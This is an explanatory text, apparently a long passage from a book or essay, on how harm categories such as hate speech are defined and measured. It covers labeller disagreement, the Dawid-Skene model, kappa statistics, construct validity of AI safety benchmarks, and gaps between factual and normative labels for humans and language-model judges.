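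The measurement instrument is whatever people use to find the patterns, such as instructions for labellers or for a language model. Wallach and colleagues point out that developers must also choose the labellers. Linguists may be better at recognising patterns, members of the targeted group may notice things others miss, and online workers cost less.

The measurement is the result. In Wallach and colleagues' example, which concerns text that demeans social groups, labellers count how often each pattern occurs in a text and add up the counts:

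*M* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ

where *x*ᵢ is the number of times pattern *i* occurs. Even this simple sum contains a decision about the concept, because it gives a mild stereotype as much weight as a comparison with vermin. Someone who objects to that is objecting to the second level, and more careful counting would not answer the objection.

Agarwal and colleagues produced three versions of the systematised concept to test whether AI could help write it. For the first, they asked OpenAI's o3 model for one. For the second, several copies of o3 reviewed the literature, discussed it in the roles of different experts, and then wrote a draft and criticised it. For the third, the researchers translated the Gab Hate Corpus's published definitions into the same format by hand.

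An expert on hateful content then spent about 15 hours assessing the three versions, scoring them from 1 (lowest) to 5. All three got 1 for clarity. The AI versions scored higher than the handmade one on how easily the concept could be connected to observable text (2 against 1) and on fine distinctions (3 against 1). The researchers warn against concluding that the published work is inferior, since its authors had not written it for this format.

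The flaws were ordinary drafting errors, like the contradictory instructions about mopeds in the *Mixed Signals* guide, and better drafting could fix them. One AI version defined target groups by a list of characteristics, then omitted some of them from the options a labeller could choose. Another definition was circular, explaining race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". The handmade version described explicit rhetoric as "unambiguous in its potential to be hateful", which is little help to a labeller who doesn't already know what counts as hateful.

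The researchers also measured how much one version of the concept reveals about another. They labelled the same texts under both versions and tried to predict the second set of labels from the first. For each label they calculated

recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty left after seeing the first set ÷ uncertainty before)

A score of 1 means the first set of labels fully determines the second, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the second at all. The elaborate AI version and the handmade version scored 0.36 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. The highest score for any pair was 0.51. So three serious attempts to make the same concept explicit resulted in substantially different distinctions.

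The low score for hate speech does not show that hate speech is especially hard to define, because the study's other concept, empathy in conversations with AI, scored even lower, between 0.12 and 0.32, and is not a harm category. Comparing two labelling guides for pedestrians would be more useful, but nobody seems to have calculated the same figure for them.

The study is small. One expert assessed each concept, and both experts were co-authors, although they had not helped to produce the versions they assessed. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether a clearer concept leads to better labels, or whether people who build classifiers would find the method practical.

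### Whether tests of the same harm agree

Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Because nobody can look up the true amount of hatefulness in a text, Wallach and colleagues recommend gathering several kinds of evidence. People from the groups concerned may notice a gap in the definition. In one case from Wallach and colleagues' own work, the patterns for demeaning text left out calling disabled people "inspirational". Researchers can also examine the effects of using the test. A company that suppresses whatever the test flags may silence members of a group who want help writing about their own lives.

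Comparing tests provides two further kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same concept give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts give different results. A test of hate speech that always matched a test of swearing would probably be measuring swearing.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports such comparisons for five benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. These benchmarks test whether a model responds unsafely to harmful requests. All five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to measure the same things.

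Each benchmark has a set of requests and a scorer, meaning a judging model with its instructions and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined each of the five sets of requests with each of the five scorers and ran all 25 combinations on 13 openly available models. They generated each response once and gave it to all five scorers, so any difference in its scores had to come from the scorers.

The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark labelled 97% of the responses to that benchmark's requests unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer labelled about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful details. Both ideas of an unsafe response are intelligible, but they are different systematised concepts.

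Changing the scorer affected the share of unsafe responses more than changing the requests did, but for only 8 of the 13 models. The typical standard deviation in that share was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across requests. The researchers call this result suggestive.

For each of ten harm categories, they then ranked the models from least to most safe and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The convergent correlation is between different benchmarks' rankings for the same category, such as fraud. The discriminant correlation is between one benchmark's rankings for different categories, such as fraud and malware. A category passes if the convergent correlation is higher, because its results then depend more on the harm than on the benchmark.

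| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Passes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
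| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

Four of the ten categories pass, but only fraud does so by more than 0.01. With 13 models, such small margins are weak evidence. The standard is hard to meet because the discriminant correlations are high throughout, presumably since a model that complies with one kind of harmful request tends to comply with others.

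The convergent column is more informative. The benchmarks rank models in much the same order for fraud, adult content and four other categories (correlations of 0.78 to 0.85), but much less so for hate, political campaigning and privacy (below 0.4). Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the first six categories involve fairly specific behaviour, so different teams can settle on similar criteria. They also read the requests that divided the scorers most and found many borderline cases. For instance, scorers disagreed about whether ethical reflection on secretly collecting someone's travel history was unsafe.

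The paper concludes that construct validity fails for "normative and contextual" categories. "Normative" is doubtful as an explanation, because fraud also depends on norms, such as rules about property and honest dealing, yet the benchmarks agree on it almost as well as on any category. If dependence on norms were enough to prevent agreement, the benchmarks should agree on fraud about as little as they do on hate speech. More plausibly, people largely agree on what fraud involves, or a request for help with fraud is easier to recognise without context.

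Other explanations are possible. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the same heading may cover quite different requests in two benchmarks. The category that contains hate speech also contains harassment and violence, so a benchmark with many requests for slurs might rank models differently from one with many requests for threats. They call this part of their work exploratory.

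Their correlations also compare rankings of models, not labels on texts. Two scorers could rank all 13 models in the same order even if one judged nearly every response unsafe and the other judged few unsafe. They could also rank the models differently despite agreeing about nearly every response, if the models were almost equally safe.

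## What disagreement between labellers shows

A more direct check is to give several people the same text or image and compare their labels. If the labels differ, the reason may be a slip, missing information, a vague boundary or a different norm. The fix depends on the reason, because a second look corrects a slip but doesn't settle a difference over norms.

### Four sources of disagreement

Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five people label the same road users. In one street scene, four labellers marked one person as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist. The fifth did the reverse, almost certainly by mixing up the two boxes.

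Labellers can slip just as easily with text. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected tweets from a single day and found that classifiers gave high hate scores to some harmless ones, such as "emigration is a catastrophy". A tired labeller could misread "emigration" as "immigration" and take the tweet for an attack on immigration.

Sometimes an item doesn't contain enough information to label it, as with the street figure too distant to identify. Schwirten and colleagues note that public datasets usually lack the additional frames that might settle such a case. One tweet in the 2024 collection replies to another user with "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". Whether it is hateful depends on the earlier tweet, so labellers who see only the reply have to guess.

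A vague boundary between categories causes labellers to disagree even when everything relevant is visible. *CityPersons* (2017), a dataset of street images, sorts people by posture into pedestrians (who walk, run or stand), riders, sitting people and people in unusual postures. Someone perched on a railing is neither clearly standing nor clearly sitting, and a sharper photograph wouldn't settle which label applies.

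The line between hateful and merely offensive posts seems to be vague in the same way. *HateXplain* is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three people who also highlighted the words that persuaded them. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at posts that all three labellers found harmful but only some called hateful, while the others called them offensive. Of the pairs of labellers who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These labellers apparently noticed the same things but drew the line in different places.

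This evidence is limited because such posts made up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, so in most disputes at least one labeller found the post normal. Muhumuza and colleagues also concede that three labellers per post are too few to tell whether people really draw the line in different places or the differences are noise.

Labellers with different norms can disagree without finding the case difficult. "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful in the 2024 collection. One labeller might agree, while another might disagree because they think people in politics must put up with abuse. Both could understand the tweet and find it easy to label.

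Labellers can also disagree about pedestrians. *CityPersons* puts sitting people in their own class, whereas Fernández Llorca and colleagues told their labellers to count them as pedestrians. Two labellers trained on these different guides would disagree about a man on a bench, though each had followed her guide correctly. Few people have strong views about how to classify him, so either labeller would probably switch guides without complaint. But someone told to label "Greens are vermin" acceptable may follow the instruction and still think the instruction is wrong.

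Labellers bring their own norms to some pedestrian labels. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also asked for each person's apparent sex, and let labellers answer "unknown" if they felt they were relying on a stereotype. One image shows someone from behind, with a male build and a bag. Three labellers thought this was enough to assign a sex and two did not. They all saw the same figure but differed over how much evidence such a judgment needs.

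### One true label, or one for each norm

The standard way to handle disagreement is to treat it as error. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model in which each item has one true label, *t*, that nobody observes. Two probabilities describe each labeller *j*:

*a*ⱼ = P(says yes, if *t* is yes)

*b*ⱼ = P(says yes, if *t* is no)

A perfect labeller has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The model assumes that the labellers' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Since nobody knows the true labels, a program starts by guessing them, for example by majority vote. It then estimates each labeller's error rates from the guess, improves the guess by giving reliable labellers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

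Suppose ten labellers split 6–4 in favour of calling a post hateful, and each is right 80% of the time. Each yes multiplies the odds that the post is hateful by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each no divides them by 4. The four noes cancel four of the yeses, and the remaining two yeses multiply the odds by 4² = 16. If half of all posts are hateful, the probability that this one is hateful is 16/17, or 94%. If one post in a hundred is hateful, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the probability is 14%.

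Dawid and Skene's model suits the labelling of pedestrians because it requires only that a true label exists. A distant figure either was or wasn't a person, even if nobody can now find out which. Schwirten and colleagues object that work on label errors usually assumes that the true label can be observed, but Dawid and Skene's model doesn't depend on that assumption.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) questions the assumption that each item has a single correct hate-speech label. The alternative is to define the correct label relative to a norm, with *t*ₛ as the correct label under norm *s*. "Greens are vermin" is hateful under a norm that protects political groups but may not be under one that protects only race and religion. A labeller who applies norm *s* makes an error when her answer differs from *t*ₛ. If she disagrees with someone who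 applies another norm, both may be correct under their own norms. When everyone applies the same norm, this reduces to Dawid and Skene's model.

The choice between the models affects how a minority of labellers is treated. Suppose six labellers apply one norm, four apply another, and they split the same way on hundreds of posts. A program that assumes one true label will normally treat the six's answers as correct from the start, count the other four's as errors, and give those four less weight with each iteration. It will rate the four as unreliable, even though they may all have applied their norm perfectly.

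Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, used no true labels. They borrowed the Rasch model from exam scoring, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. With no correct answers, they interpreted "ability" as a labeller's tendency to say "hate" and "difficulty" as how controversial a post is. This avoids deciding which labeller is right, but it does not separate labellers who often say "hate" because they are strict from those who do so because they misread posts.

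### Six against four

A 6–4 split is close to the most that ten people can disagree. Davani and colleagues measure disagreement by the share of pairs who gave different labels. A 6–4 split gives 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs out of a possible 45, or 53%, and an even split would give 56%.

Suppose the six who said yes all come from one country and the four who said no all come from another. If each labeller independently says yes with probability 0.6, the chance that those particular six say yes and the other four say no is

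0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. Some 6–4 split is quite likely, because there are 210 ways to choose six people from ten, and 210 × 0.0012 is about 25%. What is unlikely is a split that exactly follows a line drawn in advance.

One such post is weak evidence, because independent labellers would produce about one by chance among 1,000 equally contested posts. They would hardly ever produce twenty. Since any six people will have something in common, researchers also have to choose the groups before they look at the votes.

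A split that repeatedly follows group lines is therefore evidence against independent errors as the cause. It doesn't prove that the groups have different norms, because members of a group can share a bias or lack the same information. For example, all six might have missed the same local joke. Researchers could test this by explaining the joke to them and seeing whether they change their labels.

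Davani and colleagues found a bias of this sort. They asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups and then label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point of competence people gave a group on an eight-point scale, they marked about 3% more of the posts about it as hateful. The definition of hate speech they were given doesn't mention competence, so this looks more like a bias than a norm. The effect is small, but people who share a stereotype would tend to err in the same direction.

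Shared bias can also affect how people label physical objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four image datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The labellers saw a suggested class for each object, and the researchers checked a sample without suggestions. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the share of labellers who chose that class by 16.8 percentage points. For the street scenes in the KITTI dataset, it made no such difference. Labellers who all follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong.

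### Panels from five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether labellers' disagreements were related to their nationality. They collected 1,580 English posts, and five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post. All the labellers first read the same definition and examples, and the majority in each country determined that country's label.

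The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Those from Australia and Britain matched most often, on 83.7%, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

To test whether nationality mattered, the researchers drew two random panels of five from each post's 25 labels, regardless of the labellers' nationality, and compared the two majorities. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random panels agreed on about 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The figure for Singapore and South Africa is more than eight standard deviations lower, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

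Nationality had a modest effect. Random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts and national panels on about 21% on average, so most of the disagreement remained when the researchers stopped sorting people by country. People from the same country also disagreed a lot with each other.

Lee and colleagues hired Singaporeans through one company, Americans through another and everyone else through a third, so the Singaporean labels may be unusual partly because of who signs up with the first company. But the American and British panels also came from different companies, and they agreed more often than random panels did.

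A real difference between countries can also come from something other than norms. The British panel labelled one post hateful, presumably because it contained a British slur for Travellers, but the Australian panel did not label it hateful. The Australians may have minded the word less or may not have known it. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal bias on divisive topics. The causes of disagreement were also hard to label, since the two researchers at first agreed only moderately about them, with a kappa of 0.556.

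### Changing the instructions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) varied the labellers' instructions instead of their nationality. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets to label as hateful or not.

The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" On average, two members gave the same label 73.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers, was only 0.20.

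The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines to follow. Agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78.

The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Its agreement was 72.5% and its kappa was 0.15, no better than in the group that went by personal feeling. Labellers within each of these two groups also disagreed about mostly the same posts, which suggests that people with only a short definition fall back on their own views.

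In the experiment, detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, cutting it from 26% to 6%. Most of it therefore probably came from vague boundaries and different norms. All three groups saw the same tweets, so none had more context, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contained far more careless people. The estimate is rough, because guidelines may also make people more attentive or tell them what to do when context is missing. The experiment also can't separate the effects of vagueness and norms, because detailed guidelines reduce both.

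Röttger and colleagues distinguish "descriptive" labelling, in which labellers give their own views, from "prescriptive" labelling, in which they apply a single view written into the guidelines. In prescriptive labelling, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Dawid and Skene's model then makes sense even for hate speech, because the guidelines set one norm for everybody. Researchers who use descriptive labelling want to record differences of opinion, but they still have to tell these apart from mistakes.

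### Why rare posts inflate agreement

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues used the prescriptive approach for HateDay, their dataset of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They recruited three labellers for each of eight languages and four countries. Each team practised on batches of 100 posts until its score on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, reached 0.7. The teams then labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. All three labellers agreed on 93.4% of tweets, two of the three agreed on another 6.4%, and all three differed on 0.2%.

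This doesn't show that the three labellers could agree on what is hateful. As with the Instagram messages, the class was rare. Only about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so the labellers could disagree about every one of those and still agree unanimously on the other 99.3%.

The practice batches are better evidence. They came from existing hate speech datasets, where hateful posts are usually much more common, so the teams couldn't have reached 0.7 just by recognising harmless tweets.

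Chance-corrected measures such as Fleiss' kappa deal with this problem by comparing the observed agreement, *P*, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

kappa = (*P* − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five people label more than 5,000 road users, and the results show how much correcting for chance agreement matters. The labellers agreed 95.0% of the time on how a person was travelling (on foot or by bicycle, for example) and 94.7% of the time on whether the person was an adult or a child. Chance agreement was 68.8% for travel but 90.9% for age, because nearly everyone was an adult. Kappa was therefore 0.84 for travel but only 0.42 for age.

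Kappa can also make labellers look worse than they are, because a few disagreements bring it down sharply when one class is very rare.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) later studied 540,000 tweets from the same day. They report that people agree most about extreme hate speech and only moderately at the boundary between hate and non-hate.

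### Agreement about people and vehicles

Recent studies of hate speech mostly find less agreement than studies of road users. For *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of videos in Mexican Spanish, two people labelled each clip as hateful, offensive or neither, and their kappa was 0.416. When the labellers disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe label so that there would be enough examples of each class, which meant a clip could be recorded as hateful in the ground truth when only one labeller thought it was.

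*Explain the Flag* (2026) reports more agreement for tweets, with an alpha of 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, reports a kappa of about 0.86 for vehicle types.

| What people labelled | Study | Kappa or alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of vehicle | *BMD-45* | 0.86 |
| How a person is travelling | Fernández Llorca and colleagues | 0.84 |
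| Hate speech, with detailed guidelines | Röttger and colleagues | 0.78 |
| Hate speech in three languages | *Explain the Flag* | 0.54 to 0.74 |
| A person's skin tone, as light or dark | Fernández Llorca and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Hate speech in videos | *MexHat* | 0.42 |
| Hate speech, within each of five countries | Lee and colleagues | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Hate speech, with a short definition | Röttger and colleagues | 0.15 |

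The studies used different measures, classes and samples, so small differences between rows mean little. But the ranges clearly overlap. With detailed guidelines, labellers agreed about hate speech almost as much as about how someone was travelling. They agreed much less about skin tone, a physical feature that is often hard to judge in a photograph and that the researchers had divided into two classes. Low agreement is therefore not a reliable sign that a class depends on norms.

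The scores for road users also don't count people whom labellers missed, which is a common kind of error. Fernández Llorca and colleagues asked only about people whom earlier labellers had already marked with a box.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues looked for missed pedestrians in the KITTI dataset. Eleven people answered each question about each figure, and they usually agreed. In a set of images with 896 labelled pedestrians, the researchers found 228 more whom the original labels had missed and 156 whose boxes were badly placed. They didn't count very small figures or areas that users of the dataset are meant to ignore.

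They also compared two ways of asking about a figure. Labellers were asked either "Is the object a pedestrian?" or two separate questions, whether it was a real human and what it was doing. If 90% of labellers said it was human and 80% said it was standing or walking, its score as a pedestrian was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The single question produced several hundred more errors, but the researchers counted errors against labels from the two-question method, which biased the comparison in that method's favour. Splitting the question plausibly helps because labellers no longer have to decide whether "pedestrian" covers a mannequin or someone on a scooter.

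In their 2026 relabelling of four datasets, Penquitt and colleagues found the same pattern for objects in general. In every dataset, wrong classes made up at most 2.6% of the original labels, while missing objects amounted to at least 8.4%, so the main problem with images was that labellers overlooked things. In *HateXplain*, by contrast, people often highlighted the same words but chose different classes. Part of this difference comes from the tasks, because a labeller has to search a street scene for people but is given each post to judge.

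### What high agreement proves

If labellers work separately, see no suggested answers and agree far more often than chance would predict, they are almost certainly following a shared rule. This matters because a classifier can't learn a rule that its labellers apply inconsistently. But agreement doesn't show that the rule is right. *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three labellers who all agree that "cats are better than dogs", which shows only what the three of them prefer.

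In *Explain the Flag*, the labellers of French tweets agreed with one another more closely than those of English or Greek tweets, but their labels matched the dataset's original labels especially poorly. *Explain the Flag* attributes the mismatch to a narrower definition of hate speech in the original dataset. Both sets of labels could be internally consistent, and measuring agreement within each set would not show which definition was better.

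The same is true of pedestrians: labellers could follow the *nuScenes* benchmark's classes in perfect agreement and still leave out every wheelchair user.

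## Whether rule violations can be computed from factual labels

Labellers seemed to make fewer mistakes about pedestrians when Penquitt and colleagues replaced one question about each figure with two simpler ones. A developer could try the same with harassment or hate speech by listing the features a written rule forbids, having people or software look for each one, and inferring a violation if any is present. Nobody would have to judge whether a message breaks the rule, because the list would contain the whole norm and applying it would take only perception, as with pedestrians.

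For a rule that forbids *k* features, the proposal is

*V*(*x*) = *A*₁(*x*) ∨ *A*₂(*x*) ∨ … ∨ *A*ₖ(*x*)

where *x* is the item, each *A* is true if the item has that feature, ∨ means "or", and *V* is true if the item breaks the rule. Any one feature is sufficient for a violation, and having at least one is necessary, so the list specifies the class completely once it is clear what counts as each feature. Nobody has managed that for pedestrians.

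A factual label records whether a feature is present in an item, while a normative label records whether the item breaks the rule. The proposal assumes that a verdict computed from factual labels will match the normative label.

Most real policies can't be expressed with "or" alone. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke parts of the policies of platforms such as Meta and TikTok into 93 elementary rules and 92 relations between them. In one common relation, an exception overrides a ban. For example, a policy may ban depictions of sexual violence but allow them in posts that condemn it. Adding a feature to an "or" formula can add violations but never remove them, so an exception needs a different form, such as *A* ∧ ¬*E*, meaning that the forbidden feature is present and the exception does not apply. Such formulas, like the checklist of Girón and colleagues, still compute the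 verdict from answers about features.

### Four invented codes

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using rules simple enough for the plain "or" formula. They surveyed real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines, and wrote a short code of each type that prohibited three features.

| Code | Forbidden features |
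| --- | --- |
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets | A dog that is large, is not well groomed or appears aggressive |
| Comments | Negative comments about sensitive personal characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

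They avoided features that depend on somebody's intentions or take expert knowledge to detect, because those would have made the proposal harder to carry out, but they kept vague features such as "large".

Each code had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people answered three yes-or-no questions about the features without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the formula to each person's answers. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked which features justified their answer. Nobody worked in both conditions for the same code. (The researchers call the factual condition "descriptive", a word that Röttger and colleagues use for something else.)

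Suppose the item is a photograph of a stocky dog with its mouth open. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the procedure.

| Question | Yes, without the rule | Yes, with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the dog large? | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Is it badly groomed? | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Does it appear aggressive? | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Does it break the pet code? | 14 of 20 (computed) | 6 of 20 (stated) |

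In the first group, four people thought the dog was both large and aggressive, so 11 + 1 + 6 − 4 = 14 people marked at least one feature. The formula counts each of those 14 as finding a violation, although nobody asked them about one. In the second group, six people said the dog broke the code, and one of them gave two reasons. If the majority decides, the dog is banned under the first set of labels and allowed under the second.

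### How far the labels diverged

In all four settings, the factual labels implied more violations than people found when asked directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also more likely to say the feature was present if they had not seen the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. Verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and the other two codes fell in between. The dog above would count as significantly different, but a dog with 13 votes in one condition and 7 in the other would not, because 20 people per condition are too few for a gap of that size to be significant. The figure for meals may therefore be too low.

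The test flagged 3.5% of comments, but a test of this kind can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference, so this figure is not evidence that any particular comment was affected. The average over all 2,000 comments is better evidence of an effect, because the gap was small but too consistent to be chance.

The comment code matters most because it is the closest to what platforms do. Its small gap might mean that the formula works well enough for moderation, but it might also arise because the code's features are less factual than the others. Someone deciding whether language is "obscene" is judging what people may acceptably say, even if she has never seen the forum's rules, whereas deciding whether a dog is large takes no such judgment. If this explains the small gap, the formula comes close for comments only because labellers, while answering the factual questions, make part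 of the normative judgment that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, since the comments differed from the photographs in many other ways.

The percentages also don't estimate how often the problem would arise in practice. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so borderline cases were probably more common than on a real forum. The rules were invented, and no dog owner risked losing a home. The labellers were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada, and moderators or building managers might answer differently.

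### What classifiers learn from each set

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either factual or normative labels, then tested them all on new items against normative labels. For all four codes, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations.

The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise (wrong labels) to the training data, or from discarding 50% to 95% of that data. For comments, a larger model trained on factual labels was 2.12% more accurate than a smaller one. Training the smaller model on normative labels instead improved its accuracy by 5.54%. The comment results varied considerably between training runs, and some differences were not statistically significant.

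These models are small by current standards, but a more capable classifier would have the same problem, because it would learn to predict the factual labels more accurately, including where they differ from people's verdicts.

The comparison uses normative labels as the ground truth. If the researchers had tested the classifiers against the computed verdicts, the ones trained on factual labels would presumably have done better. The results show that the choice of question strongly affects a classifier, but they can't show which question a developer should ask.

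### Explanations for the gap

People disagree about vague terms such as "large" and "high sugar content", and the gap was widest where they disagreed. Among meals on which the factual labels were at least 20% split, the share with significantly different verdicts rose to as much as 63%. Vagueness makes a gap possible, but it doesn't explain why the people who saw the rule were more lenient, because vagueness alone should scatter answers in the same way in both conditions.

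The people who saw the rule also knew more about the setting, which could have changed their answers, since an outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore ran a third condition, in which people answered the factual questions knowing what the answers were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their labels still differed significantly from the normative labels for all four codes. For meals and pets, the added context did not significantly change the factual labels. For comments, it increased the share of items with different verdicts from about 4% to 10%. Missing context therefore explains little of the gap, though people in this condition learned only the setting and not the rule.

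The researchers ran two checks on whether the form of the question affected people's answers. People gave similar answers when asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it, and when they considered the features before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. Both checks used a subsample of the items, so they could have missed small effects.

Careless answers could also add up. Someone who wrongly says yes to 5% of factual questions will mark at least one absent feature on

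1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of items that have none, because the formula gives her three chances to find a violation by mistake. A person who answers one question about the rule has only one chance. This could account for part of the gap in verdicts. It doesn't easily explain why people also gave different answers about single features, where nothing adds up.

Balagopalan and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people give whoever they are judging the benefit of the doubt. Calling a medium-sized dog large merely misdescribes it, but wrongly finding a violation could harm someone. Suppose a labeller thinks that yes is the right answer with probability *p*, and that a wrong yes costs *c*₁ and a wrong no costs *c*₀. Saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁ and saying no has an expected cost of *p* *c*₀, so she should say yes when

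*p* > *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₀)

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, a labeller who thinks a dog counts as large with probability *p* will say yes whenever *p* is above one half. If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, she will say yes only when *p* is above two thirds. A labeller who is 60% sure that the dog counts as large will then call it large in the factual condition but find no violation in the normative one, even though her view of the dog is the same in both.

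This explains why the gap is towards leniency and why it is widest for close calls. But the researchers did not measure how serious labellers thought a mistake would be, and Balagopalan told MIT News for *Study* that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The differences between the codes also fit the explanation poorly. Concern for the person being judged should matter most for clothing, where the person is in the photograph, yet the gap was larger for meals, though meals may have included more close calls.

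Labellers who see a rule may also think about what it is for. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one, a restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets disturb customers, and a blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog. Both wording and purpose affected whether people said someone had broken the rule. A labeller who knows that the pet code is for apartments might similarly decide that a large dog asleep on a sofa doesn't violate it. Purpose can also favour finding a violation that the wording doesn't cover, as when a customer brings a noisy monkey into the restaurant. The pet code offered fewer opportunities for this, because the researchers had picked photographs that arguably showed a forbidden feature.

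An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the penalty. The owner of a dog that breaks the code could risk a reminder in one version and the loss of the apartment in another. The benefit-of-the-doubt explanation predicts more lenient verdicts in the second version. The explanation based on the rule's purpose predicts no change, because the purpose is the same in both.

### Tests with language models

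Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026, either with people or by testing language models in both conditions. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They asked six language models whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules from OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. Each model judged all the rules at once and also each rule separately.

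If breaking one rule breaks the set, a model that finds a violation of any single rule should also find a violation of the set. This is the "or" formula applied to rules instead of features. With all 57 rules, the models departed from it in 40% to 80% of conversations, almost always because they judged the whole set more leniently. In one conversation, an AI assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violation when it judged the full set.

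When the models judged all the rules in a single response, their verdict on the set almost always followed logically from their verdicts on the individual rules. But the individual verdicts changed, much as people's answers about single features changed once they had seen the rule.

The disagreement increased with the number of rules, starting at 10% to 30% of conversations when there were only two. This increase could occur even if a longer list didn't make a model more lenient about each rule. If judging each rule separately produced one extra violation per hundred conversations, independently of the other rules, 57 rules would produce at least one extra violation in 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, of conversations.

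Liao and colleagues' result shows that the formula can fail even when all the labels are normative. It is not a replication, because all their questions were about violations.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compared a normative question with a predictive one. Models said either what outcome each person should get or what outcome each was most likely to get. Removing the word "should" made almost no difference as long as the instructions still told the model that it was the "sole decision maker". Apparently, the models treated the question as normative because they were told that the decision was theirs. The same effect is worth testing in people, since crowd workers who label photographs may not feel that they are deciding anything.

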